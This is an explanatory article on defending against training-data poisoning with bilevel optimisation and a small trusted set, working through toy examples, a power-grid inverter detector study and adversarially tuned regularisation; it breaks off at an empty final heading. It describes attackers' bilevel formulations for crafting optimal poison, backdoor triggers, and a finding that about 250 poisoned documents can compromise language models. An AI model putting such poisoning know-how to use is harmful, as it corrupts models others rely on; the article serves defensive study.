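# Bilevel optimisation as a defence against data poisoning with a small trusted set

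## Data poisoning, the trusted set and the two nested problems

In data poisoning, an attacker alters a machine learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. The attacker may add examples, change existing ones or swap their labels. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input to the trained model. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and corrupted a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

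One family of defences uses a small set of verified examples, the trusted set, to guide how a model learns from a much larger set of unchecked examples, the untrusted data. This is bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The inner problem fits the model to the untrusted data. The outer problem adjusts the settings of that fit, such as how much each example counts, until the fitted model does well on the trusted set.

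Developers often collect training data in ways that let outsiders poison it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that attackers can plant corrupted material on the web for a scraper to pick up, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. The amount of corrupted material can be tiny. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains that the collection still pointed to. For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which about 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters,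 although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

### What attackers want

Training searches for the parameters that give the lowest total loss, where the loss on an example measures how wrong the model is on it. Every example pulls the parameters towards values that fit it. Ordinary training gives planted examples the same weight as clean ones, so an attacker who chooses the planted examples well can change the model a lot with only a few.

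*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks by their goal, and most later work does the same. An indiscriminate attack, also called an "untargeted" or "availability" attack, raises the model's error in general. In the classic example, an attacker targets the spam filter SpamBayes by sending spam filled with words from ordinary correspondence. These messages are correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as a sign of spam and blocks so much legitimate mail that it becomes unusable.

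In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a wrong output on a few chosen inputs and normal behaviour everywhere else. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of Venomave, an attack on speech recognition that makes the system misrecognise a specific digit when a specific person says it.

A backdoor ties the wrong output to a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to any input. In a well-known demonstration, the trigger was a small yellow sticker. The attacker added mislabelled images with the sticker to the training data. The resulting classifier identified stop signs correctly unless they had the sticker, in which case it classified them as speed limit signs. The attacker therefore has to poison the data before training and add the trigger to an input afterwards.

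These goals differ in how much they affect ordinary test results. NIST notes that indiscriminate attacks usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy, because they degrade the model broadly. A targeted attack or a backdoor can leave those measures almost unchanged, so a defence that judges a model by its loss on clean examples may largely miss the damage. Checking labels does not catch clean-label attacks, which can serve any of the three goals. The attacker leaves every label correct and alters only the inputs, often too slightly for a person to notice.

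### The trusted set, and two meanings of "unlabelled"

The trusted set is small because someone has to verify its examples one by one. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that altered images and left the labels intact. Careful inspection is evidently needed, and the time it takes grows in proportion to the number of examples. Published defences need very different numbers of clean examples. Some need 100, several need 1,000, and one needs 20% of the training data, which is 10,000 images on the benchmark CIFAR-10. Work on the optimisation methods themselves uses even more. *SGHA* (2026) tests whether a bilevel method gives low weight to corrupted examples, using 15,750 clean validation examples and 38,500 training examples. Such a result shows that the optimiser works, but it is weaker evidence that the defence would work with only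 a hundred verified examples.

This literature uses "unlabelled" for two different gaps in the data. In semi-supervised learning, where a learner combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, an unlabelled example is one with no class, such as a photograph that nobody has marked as a cat or a dog. An attacker can poison this data just by supplying inputs. NIST describes targeted attacks that do this with a small fraction of the unlabelled examples.

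In intrusion detection, an unlabelled record is one that nobody has marked as "attack" or "normal". *Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (ul Abdeen, Roy and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 such records from power-grid equipment. Each contains measurements and the command that the equipment received. The command gives the model a target to fit, but an attacker may have falsified it. The trusted set consists of 200 further records that are labelled, a fifth of which are anomalies. "Trusted" here means that the labels are correct, and the set is useful partly because it contains known attacks.

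### The general form

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the model and $\lambda$ for the outer variables, the settings that the defender can adjust. The defence then solves

$$\min_{\lambda} \; F(\lambda) = L_{\text{trusted}}\big(\theta^*(\lambda)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\lambda) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{untrusted}}(\theta, \lambda).$$

On the right is the inner problem: for a given $\lambda$, find the parameters with the lowest loss on the untrusted data. On the left is the outer problem: choose the $\lambda$ whose fitted parameters have the lowest loss on the trusted set. In this basic form $\lambda$ does not appear in the trusted loss directly. It acts only through the model that it produces. (Some defences add an outer variable that does appear there, such as the threshold above which a detector raises an alarm.)

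The outer variables can be a single number, such as the strength of a penalty on large parameters, or a long list of numbers. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) uses a common kind of list, with one weight $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 for each training example. Its inner loss is $\sum_i \lambda_i \ell_i(\theta) + \alpha\|\theta\|^2$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and the last term discourages large parameters. Each weight scales its example's influence on training, from none at 0 to full strength at 1.

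Evaluating $F$ at one setting of $\lambda$ takes a complete training run. A defender could try a grid of values for one or two outer variables, but this is impractical for 50,000 weights. The defender instead needs the hypergradient, the gradient of $F$ with respect to $\lambda$, which gives the direction in which to change all the weights at once. For the hypergradient to make sense, $\theta^*(\lambda)$ should be a single point that moves smoothly as $\lambda$ changes. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, obtain this in the standard case by assuming a smooth and strongly convex inner loss, roughly a bowl that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Penalised linear models satisfy this assumption, but neural networks generally do not. Because neural network training also rarely reaches an exact minimum, the hypergradient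 is only an approximation for these models.

### A worked example

In a minimal example, the model is a single number $\theta$ and the three untrusted points are 1, 1.2 and 8. The inner loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i(\theta - x_i)^2$, which is minimised at the weighted mean of the points. With all three weights equal to 1, $\theta^* = 10.2/3 = 3.4$, which is not close to any of them. The trusted set contains one value, 1.1, and the outer loss is half the squared gap between $\theta^*$ and that value, so it starts at $\tfrac12(3.4 - 1.1)^2 \approx 2.65$.

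The derivative for weight $i$ is a product of two rates. Raising the weight pulls the mean towards $x_i$ at the rate $(x_i - \theta^*)/3$, where 3 is the sum of the weights. Raising the mean increases the outer loss at the rate $\theta^* - 1.1 = 2.3$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda_i} = \frac{(\theta^* - 1.1)(x_i - \theta^*)}{3}.$$

| Point | Effect of its weight on the mean | Derivative of the outer loss | Weight after a step of size 0.2 |
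|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −1.84 | 1.37 |
| 1.2 | −0.73 | −1.69 | 1.34 |
| 8 | +1.53 | +3.53 | 0.29 |

Gradient descent moves each weight against its derivative, so it lowers the weight of the outlier and raises the other two. After this one step, the weighted mean is about 1.78 and the outer loss has fallen to 0.23. The weight of the 8 fell because a larger weight would have moved the mean further from the trusted value, so the defender never had to mark the 8 as poison.

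One trusted number cannot determine three weights. In the same example, weights of 69, 0 and 1 produce a mean of $(69 + 8)/70 = 1.1$, which makes the outer loss exactly zero even though the outlier keeps a positive weight and a good point gets none.

### Four ways to get the hypergradient

When $\lambda$ acts only through $\theta^*$, the general formula has the same ingredients as the example:

$$\nabla F(\lambda) = -\,\nabla^2_{\lambda\theta} L_{\text{untrusted}} \, \big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} L_{\text{untrusted}}\big]^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{trusted}}.$$

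From right to left, the three factors are the effect of the parameters on the trusted loss (2.3 in the example), the inverse (1/3) of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss, and the effect of each outer variable on the inner gradient ($3.4 - x_i$). The inverse Hessian is the difficult factor to compute, because a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert.

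Implicit differentiation approximately solves the linear system in the formula without forming the inverse Hessian. Differentiating through the training steps, also called unrolling, applies the chain rule backwards through the updates that produced the model, and usually has to keep those updates in memory. A one-step look-ahead makes a single trial update on the untrusted data and differentiates the trusted loss after it, which amounts to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. A penalty method optimises $\theta$ and $\lambda$ together and adds a penalty for any excess of the inner loss over its minimum, so it needs only first derivatives.

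The worked example has just one parameter, so the look-ahead would change only the length of the step. With many parameters, it can also change the direction. Liao and colleagues tested the identity approximation on small linear regressions and found a relative error in the inverse Hessian of 17% with 10 parameters and 49% with 500. For large neural networks, there is often no alternative that takes less computation than this approximation.

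### The attacker's version of the problem

All of this machinery serves attackers equally well. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) applies one algorithm both to cleaning noisy data and to constructing poison. The attacker's problem in its basic form is

$$\max_{D_p} \; L_{\text{clean}}\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big), \qquad \theta^*(D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta;\, D \cup D_p),$$

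where $D$ is the honest training data and $D_p$ the poison. The victim's training is again the inner problem. The outer goal is now to raise the loss on clean data, and the outer variables are the poisoned examples themselves. For a targeted attack the attacker minimises instead, taking as the outer loss the model's loss on the chosen input paired with the false label.

In the example of the mean, suppose the attacker controls the third point. The outer loss grows as that point moves outwards, so the attacker does best by placing it as far away as the rules permit. If it were at 80, the mean would be 27.4. A useful formulation must therefore limit the poison. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, fix the number of added points and their labels and let the attacker choose only the features, each between 0 and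 1. They trace the bilevel approach to work by Biggio and colleagues in 2012 on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Even for logistic regression, where the inner problem has a unique solution, they find it difficult to certify that a given attack is the worst possible.

Attacks that fall short of the worst case still do considerable harm. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) reports a regression experiment in which the attacker could change the target values by at most 3% of their overall magnitude. The validation error more than doubled from its clean value of 8.48, though the experiment made the strong assumption that the attacker had access to every training point. Liao and colleagues limited the poison ratio to 3% and compared optimised examples with plain label flipping. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the optimised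 poison reduced accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and label flipping reduced it by 1.5. For a small image network, the reductions were 3.4 and 0.2 points. A defence tested only against random label errors has therefore been tested against a much weaker attack than the optimised poisoning it is meant to stop.

### Why not simply add the trusted examples to the training data?

The obvious alternative is to pool the trusted and untrusted data and train once. ul Abdeen and colleagues warn that this conventional procedure may no longer be effective when the larger set contains poison. In the worked example, adding the trusted value of 1.1 to the three points moves the mean from 3.4 to 2.83, still far from 1.1, even though the trusted example makes up a quarter of the data. A hundred trusted images added to the 50,000 of CIFAR-10 would make up only about 0.2%. Pooling also discards the information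 that somebody had verified these examples, which was all that distinguished them, and leaves the poison at full weight.

The defender could count the trusted examples many times over. To bring the mean within 0.1 of the trusted value, the defender would need 66 copies of the 1.1, and would then in effect be training on the trusted set alone. This does no harm to a model with one parameter, but it does harm an image classifier. Han and colleagues argue that a model trained directly on a few dozen verified examples overfits immediately, memorising them and failing on anything new.

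With nested problems, the large set still determines the parameters, and the trusted examples only have to determine $\lambda$. One trusted value can then change the weight of every untrusted point, as it did in the table. How much this helps depends on the number of outer variables, because the outer problem can also overfit, as it did with the weights 69, 0 and 1. ul Abdeen and colleagues use two outer variables with 200 trusted records, and note that so few variables suit a small trusted set. A defender who learns 50,000 separate weights from a hundred trusted images has to determine far more variables from each image.

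## An intrusion detector for power-grid inverters

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. Utilities increasingly coordinate inverters through a central controller, which reads measurements from the network and sends each inverter a command setting how much power to deliver. An attacker who falsifies these commands can cause voltage disturbances that damage substations and household equipment. A Dutch team found some solar energy systems that are easy to reach online, as Casey (2026) describes in *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*.

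ul Abdeen and colleagues place their intrusion detector at the inverter. An attacker who has altered the central software can make false commands look legitimate there, but has more trouble deceiving a detector that relies on local measurements. Inverters have little computing power, so the detector uses a linear model with four coefficients to predict the command that the inverter should receive:

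$$\hat p = \theta_1 + \theta_2\, p_L + \theta_3\, q_L + \theta_4\, p_{\max}.$$

Here $p_L$ and $q_L$ are the local demand for active and reactive power, and $p_{\max}$ is the inverter's generation limit. The detector raises an alarm if the actual command $p$ differs from $\hat p$ by more than a threshold $\tau$.

The coefficients are fitted to historical records, so an attacker can shift the prediction by poisoning those records. Later, in an evasion attack, the attacker can try to send a false command that falls within $\tau$ of the prediction. ul Abdeen and colleagues treat the two attacks together because an error in the fitted model causes an error in detection.

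### The inner and outer problems

Write $x_i = (1, p_L, q_L, p_{\max})$ for the inputs of record $i$ and $p_i$ for its command. The inner problem fits the model to the 1,000 unlabelled records:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta}\; \tfrac12 \sum_i (\theta\cdot x_i - p_i + \delta_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

Each record has its own correction $\delta_i$, which can absorb part of the gap between prediction and command, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit. If $\lambda$ is very large, all corrections are zero and the fit is ordinary least squares. If $\lambda$ is small, the fit corrects almost every record. At intermediate values, most corrections are exactly zero, and the few nonzero ones should mark the poisoned commands.

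The outer problem chooses $\lambda$ and $\tau$ on the 200 trusted records, with $y_j = +1$ for an attack and $-1$ for a normal record:

$$\min_{\lambda,\,\tau}\; \sum_j \log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(-y_j\,(|\theta^*(\lambda)\cdot x_j - p_j| - \tau)\big)\Big).$$

This loss is low when prediction errors are well above the threshold for attacks and well below it for normal records. The outer problem therefore favours a model that separates attacks from normal commands, even if another model predicts the commands more accurately.

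### Why the corrections give the Huber loss

The inner problem has 1,004 unknowns, 1,000 of which can be eliminated by hand. For a fixed $\theta$, the problem for one record is to minimise $\tfrac12(r+\delta)^2 + \lambda|\delta|$ over a single number $\delta$, where $r = \theta\cdot x_i - p_i$ is the error on that record.

If the best $\delta$ is negative, the derivative is $r + \delta - \lambda$, which is zero at $\delta = \lambda - r$. This value is negative only if $r > \lambda$. By the same argument, a positive $\delta$ must equal $-r - \lambda$, which requires $r < -\lambda$. If $|r| \le \lambda$, neither case applies and the best correction is zero. When $|r| > \lambda$, the correction removes the part of the error that exceeds $\lambda$ and leaves an error of size $\lambda$.

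Substituting this back gives the cost of the record. Without a correction the cost is $\tfrac12 r^2$. With one, it is $\tfrac12\lambda^2$ for the remaining error plus $\lambda(|r|-\lambda)$ for the correction, so that

$$\rho_\lambda(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \lambda,\\ \lambda|r| - \tfrac12\lambda^2 & \text{if } |r| > \lambda. \end{cases}$$

This is the Huber loss. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents it as a compromise between the squared loss, which is smooth but sensitive to outliers, and the absolute loss, which resists outliers but has a kink at zero. The Huber loss resists outliers because its slope, which determines how strongly a record influences the model, stops growing once the error reaches $\lambda$, whereas the slope of the squared loss keeps growing in proportion to the error.

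Statisticians knew of this equivalence well before anyone applied it to inverters. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) proves a slightly more general version and credits earlier ones. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2013) adds that the fitted model is the least-squares fit to the data minus the corrections. The protection depends on the absolute value in the penalty. *Robust Data Fusion via Subsampling* (2025) carries out the same elimination with a squared penalty and obtains the squared loss times a constant, which gives no protection.

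### The derivative of the model with respect to λ

To improve $\lambda$ by gradient descent, the defender needs to know how the fitted model moves when $\lambda$ changes. Sort the records into three groups: $U$, where the error is smaller than $\lambda$ and the record goes uncorrected; $H$, where the prediction is too high by more than $\lambda$; and $L$, where it is too low by more than $\lambda$. At the minimum all the pulls cancel:

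$$\sum_{i\in U} (\theta^*\cdot x_i - p_i)\,x_i + \lambda\Big(\sum_{i\in H} x_i - \sum_{i\in L} x_i\Big) = 0.$$

A small enough change in $\lambda$ moves no record from one group to another, as long as none sits exactly on a boundary. Both sides can then be differentiated with respect to $\lambda$. With $A = \sum_{i\in U} x_i x_i^\top$, the result is

$$A\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\lambda} + \sum_{i\in H} x_i - \sum_{i\in L} x_i = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\lambda} = A^{-1}\Big(\sum_{i\in L} x_i - \sum_{i\in H} x_i\Big).$$

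This is a simple case of implicit differentiation. $A$ is the Hessian of the inner loss, a four-by-four matrix that is easy to invert. In each round, the algorithm solves the inner problem exactly, computes this derivative, multiplies it by the gradient of the trusted loss with respect to $\theta$ to get the hypergradient, and takes a gradient step in $\lambda$ and $\tau$.

ul Abdeen and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor $\lambda$ in front of $A^{-1}$. Their own condition for the minimum is the balance of pulls above, and differentiating it produces no such factor. The version that they presented at a 2025 workshop on AI for cyber security, ul Abdeen and colleagues again, contains the same formula.

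### A check on four data points

If a model predicts the same value $\theta$ for every record and the four historical commands are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0, least squares gives their mean, 2.0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, only the 5.0 has an error above $\lambda$, and the balance equation becomes $3\theta - 3.0 - 0.5 = 0$, so $\theta^* = 1.167$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, $\theta^* = 1.2$. Raising $\lambda$ by 0.1 therefore raises $\theta^*$ by 0.033, a slope of 1/3. The derived formula also gives a slope of 1/3, since $A = 3$ and $L$ contains one record. The printed formula gives 0.167 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.6$.

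At $\lambda = 0.5$, the correction for the outlier is $5 - 1.167 - 0.5 = 3.333$. Subtracting it turns the 5.0 into 1.667, and the plain mean of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.667 is again 1.167. If the attacker had planted 50 instead of 5, the correction would have grown by 45 and the fit would be unchanged, whereas the least-squares fit would have moved to 13.25.

The same calculation for every $\lambda$ gives the whole path of the fit:

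| Penalty λ | Fitted value | Slope | Records that the fit corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2.0 | 0 | none |
| 0.15 to 3 | 1 + λ/3 | 1/3 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1.05 | 0 | 5.0 and 0.9 |
| below 0.05 | anything from 1 + λ to 1.1 − λ | undefined | generally all four |

The trusted set in this example has two records, a normal command of 1.0 and a falsified one of 1.4. The least-squares model predicts 2.0, so its error is 1.0 on the normal command and only 0.6 on the attack. No threshold can catch this attack without also flagging the normal command. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the errors are 0.167 and 0.233, so the attack now has the larger error, but the gap is narrow. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the gap is wider, with errors of 0.05 and 0.35.

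Gradient descent on the hypergradient moves $\lambda$ towards that better value. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.2$, raising the prediction would increase the normal record's error and reduce the attack's, and both changes raise the trusted loss. Each record contributes about $0.49 \times \tfrac13$, for a total of 0.33, so gradient descent lowers $\lambda$. The extra factor in the printed formula would halve this total, but since $\lambda$ is positive, that error alone changes the speed of the descent and not its direction.

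Another misprint could do more harm. The hypergradient contains the sign of each trusted record's error, which should be $+1$ or $-1$, but ul Abdeen and colleagues define it as 1 for positive errors and 0 otherwise. This definition, taken literally, drops every trusted record whose command is above the prediction. In the example, it would drop the attack. On real data, it could turn the step in the wrong direction, though their code may well use the correct sign.

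### Where the derivative fails

ul Abdeen and colleagues state that the squared term makes the inner problem strongly convex, and hence that its solution is unique. The last row of the path is a counterexample. At $\lambda = 0.01$, every value from 1.01 to 1.09 is optimal: two records pull the fit up, two pull it down, and all four pulls have the same size. The general reason is that the squared term depends only on the sum $\theta\cdot x_i + \delta_i$. Raising the prediction and lowering the corrections by the same amount leaves that term unchanged, and the absolute-value penalty has no curvature to settle the matter.

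The theorem still holds because it assumes that $A$ is invertible. $A$ is invertible only if the fit leaves at least four records uncorrected and their inputs differ enough, and the solution is then unique. With 1,000 records, this condition should hold unless $\lambda$ is very small. Neural networks, by contrast, commonly have many inner solutions.

The path also has corners at $\lambda = 0.15$ and $\lambda = 3$, where the slope jumps. These are mostly harmless, because *Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) requires only that the path be differentiable almost everywhere, and a path with isolated corners meets that condition. The flat stretch above $\lambda = 3$ is more of a practical concern. There the fit corrects nothing, both sums in the formula are empty, and the hypergradient for $\lambda$ is zero. A defender who starts there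 keeps the least-squares fit however bad the trusted loss is, so the starting value has to be low enough for the fit to correct some records.

### The experiments

ul Abdeen and colleagues tested the detector on a simulated feeder, a local distribution network, based on a standard 13-bus test model. They poisoned 10% or 30% of the unlabelled records by changing the command by 40%, 70% or 100% and adding a little noise. The evasion attacks at test time had the same three magnitudes. The baseline fits the model by least squares and tunes only $\tau$ on the trusted set. In the tables below, each cell gives the bilevel detector first and the baseline second, as mean percentages over ten runs.

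With 10% of the records poisoned:

| Evasion magnitude | Poison magnitude | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 86.4 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 86.2 | 59.3 / 55.8 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4 / 82.9 | 91.8 / 78.7 | 60.7 / 56.7 |
| 40% | 100% | 85.1 / 82.5 | 92.2 / 78.6 | 61.5 / 54.4 |
| 70% | 40% | 93.8 / 93.6 | 96.3 / 96.3 | 85.5 / 85.1 |
| 70% | 70% | 94.5 / 93.8 | 96.8 / 96.5 | 85.0 / 83.6 |
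| 70% | 100% | 92.6 / 91.1 | 95.8 / 95.1 | 79.5 / 79.5 |
| 100% | 40% | 93.1 / 92.2 | 96.0 / 95.6 | 82.1 / 80.0 |
| 100% | 70% | 95.4 / 95.0 | 97.3 / 97.1 | 88.0 / 87.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 94.6 / 93.4 | 96.8 / 95.7 | 86.9 / 84.4 |

With 30% of the records poisoned:

| Evasion magnitude | Poison magnitude | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 82.8 / 81.5 | 91.1 / 84.3 | 58.8 / 55.6 |
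| 40% | 70% | 82.6 / 75.3 | 90.8 / 48.1 | 61.0 / 48.8 |
| 40% | 100% | 83.6 / 71.1 | 91.3 / 44.5 | 63.2 / 47.3 |
| 70% | 40% | 94.1 / 91.8 | 96.6 / 95.4 | 83.7 / 78.0 |
| 70% | 70% | 95.0 / 87.5 | 97.1 / 79.8 | 85.6 / 73.4 |
| 70% | 100% | 93.4 / 76.9 | 96.2 / 65.3 | 83.2 / 59.0 |
| 100% | 40% | 94.0 / 93.7 | 96.5 / 96.4 | 84.7 / 84.1 |
| 100% | 70% | 92.0 / 89.2 | 95.3 / 91.8 | 82.1 / 76.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 92.9 / 83.5 | 95.9 / 75.3 | 81.6 / 69.4 |

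With 10% of the data poisoned, the bilevel detector gains 1.1 points of accuracy on average and at most 2.6. The standard deviations across runs are mostly between 2 and 4 points, so these gains are hard to distinguish from noise. With 30% poisoned, the average gain is 6.7 points, and it grows with the poison magnitude. At full magnitude and 40% evasion attacks, the bilevel detector has 83.6% accuracy and 91.3% precision, compared with 71.1% and 44.5% for the baseline. The bilevel detector's own accuracy hardly changes with the poison magnitude, as expected from a loss that caps each record's influence.

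Precision, as ul Abdeen and colleagues define it, is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. Under these definitions, accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of test records that were attacks. In the comparison just quoted, that share works out to 38% from the bilevel detector's figures and 26% from the baseline's, although both detectors were presumably tested on the same records.

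The figures are consistent if precision and recall are averages over the two classes, attack and normal, which is a common convention. On that reading, attacks made up about 22% of the test records. The bilevel detector caught only about 26% of them, with almost no false alarms. The baseline caught fewer than a tenth and raised false alarms on about a tenth of the normal records. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been 78% accurate, better than the baseline and not far below the bilevel detector. Larger attacks are easier to catch, and with the same poison the bilevel detector caught roughly two thirds of 70% evasion attacks.

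### What produced the gain

One detector uses the Huber loss and learns $\lambda$ from the trusted set, while the other uses the squared loss, which has no $\lambda$. Ul Abdeen and colleagues did not test a Huber fit with a fixed, conventional $\lambda$, so their experiments do not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of learning $\lambda$. In the four-point example, most of the improvement comes from the loss. Switching to the Huber loss with an arbitrary $\lambda$ of 0.5 moves the fit from 2.0 to 1.167, and using the best $\lambda$ then moves it only to 1.05. Whether the grid data behave the same way is unknown. The results are good evidence that least squares is a poor choice when 30% of the records are badly wrong, which statisticians already accepted, but weak evidence for the bilevel part of the scheme.

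Two other comparisons are missing. One is a grid search over $\lambda$ and $\tau$, which is practical with only two outer variables. The other, more important one is a model trained on the trusted set alone. That set contains 160 normal records and the model has four coefficients, or 40 records per coefficient, so the overfitting that rules out this option for image classifiers may not occur here.

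The baseline shows that tuning the threshold on clean data cannot repair a badly fitted model. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, using data from a water treatment testbed. They added attack records amounting to 1% to 10% of the clean data to supposedly normal training records, trained eleven detectors on the result, and set every threshold on clean labelled data. Several detectors still deteriorated, especially those that judge a record by its distance to its neighbours, while others stayed fairly stable. Ozbek and colleagues caution that clean calibration data may be an optimistic assumption, since whatever corrupted the training records can corrupt the calibration records too. The same caution applies to the 200 trusted records, whose labels ul Abdeen and colleagues assume to be correct because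 experts often cross-check them.

### How strong was the attack?

ul Abdeen and colleagues describe their attacker as stronger than those in earlier work, because it poisons as well as evades. The poison itself is crude, however. It changes commands by a fixed percentage, without regard to the model or the defence, and large isolated errors are what the Huber loss handles best.

The Huber loss can fail against carefully chosen poison. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) optimised poisoned points to attack linear regression on health, loan and house-price data. Even with the best of five thresholds, the Huber loss in one case produced 3.28 times the error of a model with no defence. The poisoned points resembled the honest data, so few had errors large enough for the Huber loss to limit their influence. The researchers' own defence, which repeatedly refits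 the model to the records with the smallest errors, stayed within 1% of the clean model's error. However, it requires the number of records to keep as an input, which a penalty learned from trusted data would not.

The defence is also vulnerable to poisoned inputs, because the correction $\delta_i$ applies only to the command. The experiments poison only commands, so they do not test this weakness. A corrected record contributes $\lambda x_i$ to the gradient, up to sign, so the cap limits the effect of an extreme command but not of an extreme input. An attacker who falsified the load measurements could make $x_i$ large and regain the influence that the Huber loss had removed.

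She and Owen demonstrate this failure on a standard artificial data set of 75 points, ten of which are outliers with extreme inputs. The absolute-value penalty flags four good points and misses all ten outliers. No choice of $\lambda$ fixes this, so a trusted set that can adjust only $\lambda$ could not help either. When She and Owen replaced the rule that shrinks every correction by $\lambda$ with one that leaves large corrections unshrunk, the fit identified exactly the ten outliers, but the problem became non-convex.

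None of these tests involves an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the poison against it. The attacks in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) defeat existing regression defences even without that knowledge.

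## Choosing regularisation strength when the attacker expects it

An attacker who knows that the defender will tune a penalty on trusted data can design the poison around that response. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) includes such an attacker in its optimisation problem. The defender trains a classifier with regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, and learns its strength on a trusted set. The attacker, who can read the trusted examples but not change them, optimises the poison to raise the loss on the same set. The attacker also knows the training data, the model and the defence. The researchers acknowledge that this much knowledge is unrealistic in most cases, but they want to measure the worst case.

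### The minimax problem

With $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, $D$ for the honest training data and $D_p$ for the poison, the problem is

$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{trusted}}\big(\theta^*(\lambda, D_p)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\lambda, D_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta;\, D\cup D_p) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

The defender and the attacker both affect the trusted loss through the same inner problem, which is ordinary penalised training. The defender changes the regularisation strength $\lambda$ to lower the loss, and the attacker changes the poisoned data $D_p$ to raise it. The defender optimises $\log \lambda$ to keep $\lambda$ positive.

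Earlier work on optimal poisoning left out the defender's response. In 2015, for example, Xiao and colleagues attacked linear classifiers with several kinds of penalty and found all of them very vulnerable, but they kept the regularisation strength the same regardless of how much poison they added. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this makes regularisation look less effective than it is, since a defender with trusted data would adjust the strength as the loss rose.

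The example of the mean shows how much the response matters. The honest points are 1 and 1.2, the trusted value is 1.1, and the attacker can place a third point anywhere from −3 to 8. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$, the fitted value is the sum of the points divided by $3+\lambda$. An attacker who expects no penalty chooses 8, which gives an outer loss of 2.65 when $\lambda = 0$. The defender can then set $\lambda$ to 6.27, which brings the fitted value to 1.1 and the loss to zero.

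An attacker who expects this response places the third point at −3 instead. The points then sum to −0.8, so the fitted value is negative. A larger penalty moves it towards zero but never past it, so the outer loss cannot fall below $\tfrac12(1.1)^2 = 0.605$. Without a penalty, this attack would have been the weaker of the two, with a loss of 0.93. No other position for the third point does more damage against a defender who adjusts the penalty.

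In the formula as written, the defender commits to $\lambda$ before the attacker chooses the poison. A real defender tunes $\lambda$ after the poison has arrived, which can only help. Both orders give 0.605 in the example, but in general the results can differ. The algorithm updates $\lambda$ and the poison together, so it looks for a saddle point, where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

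### Why a penalty limits the effect of a few points

In the example, moving one point by one unit moves the fitted value by $1/(3+\lambda)$, so a larger penalty reduces the influence of every point. Similarly, in logistic regression, one example $x_p$ contributes a gradient no longer than $\|x_p\|$, and the penalty makes the inner loss curve upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction. If $L$ is a sum over examples, adding $x_p$ therefore moves the fitted parameters by at most $\|x_p\|/\lambda$. Clean examples lose influence too, so a very strong penalty underfits. The bound does not apply to neural networks, because their inner loss is not convex.

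*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks…with the Right Hyperparameters*, a 2021 workshop paper by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, illustrates the effect with 32 training points in two classes on a plane. A single well-placed poisoned point turns the boundary between the classes substantially when there is no regularisation penalty, but shifts it only slightly when the penalty is 20. The researchers also moved the poisoned point around the plane and used 64 trusted points to find the best penalty for each position. The best penalty was much larger where the poisoned point could do the most damage.

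### Differentiating through the training run

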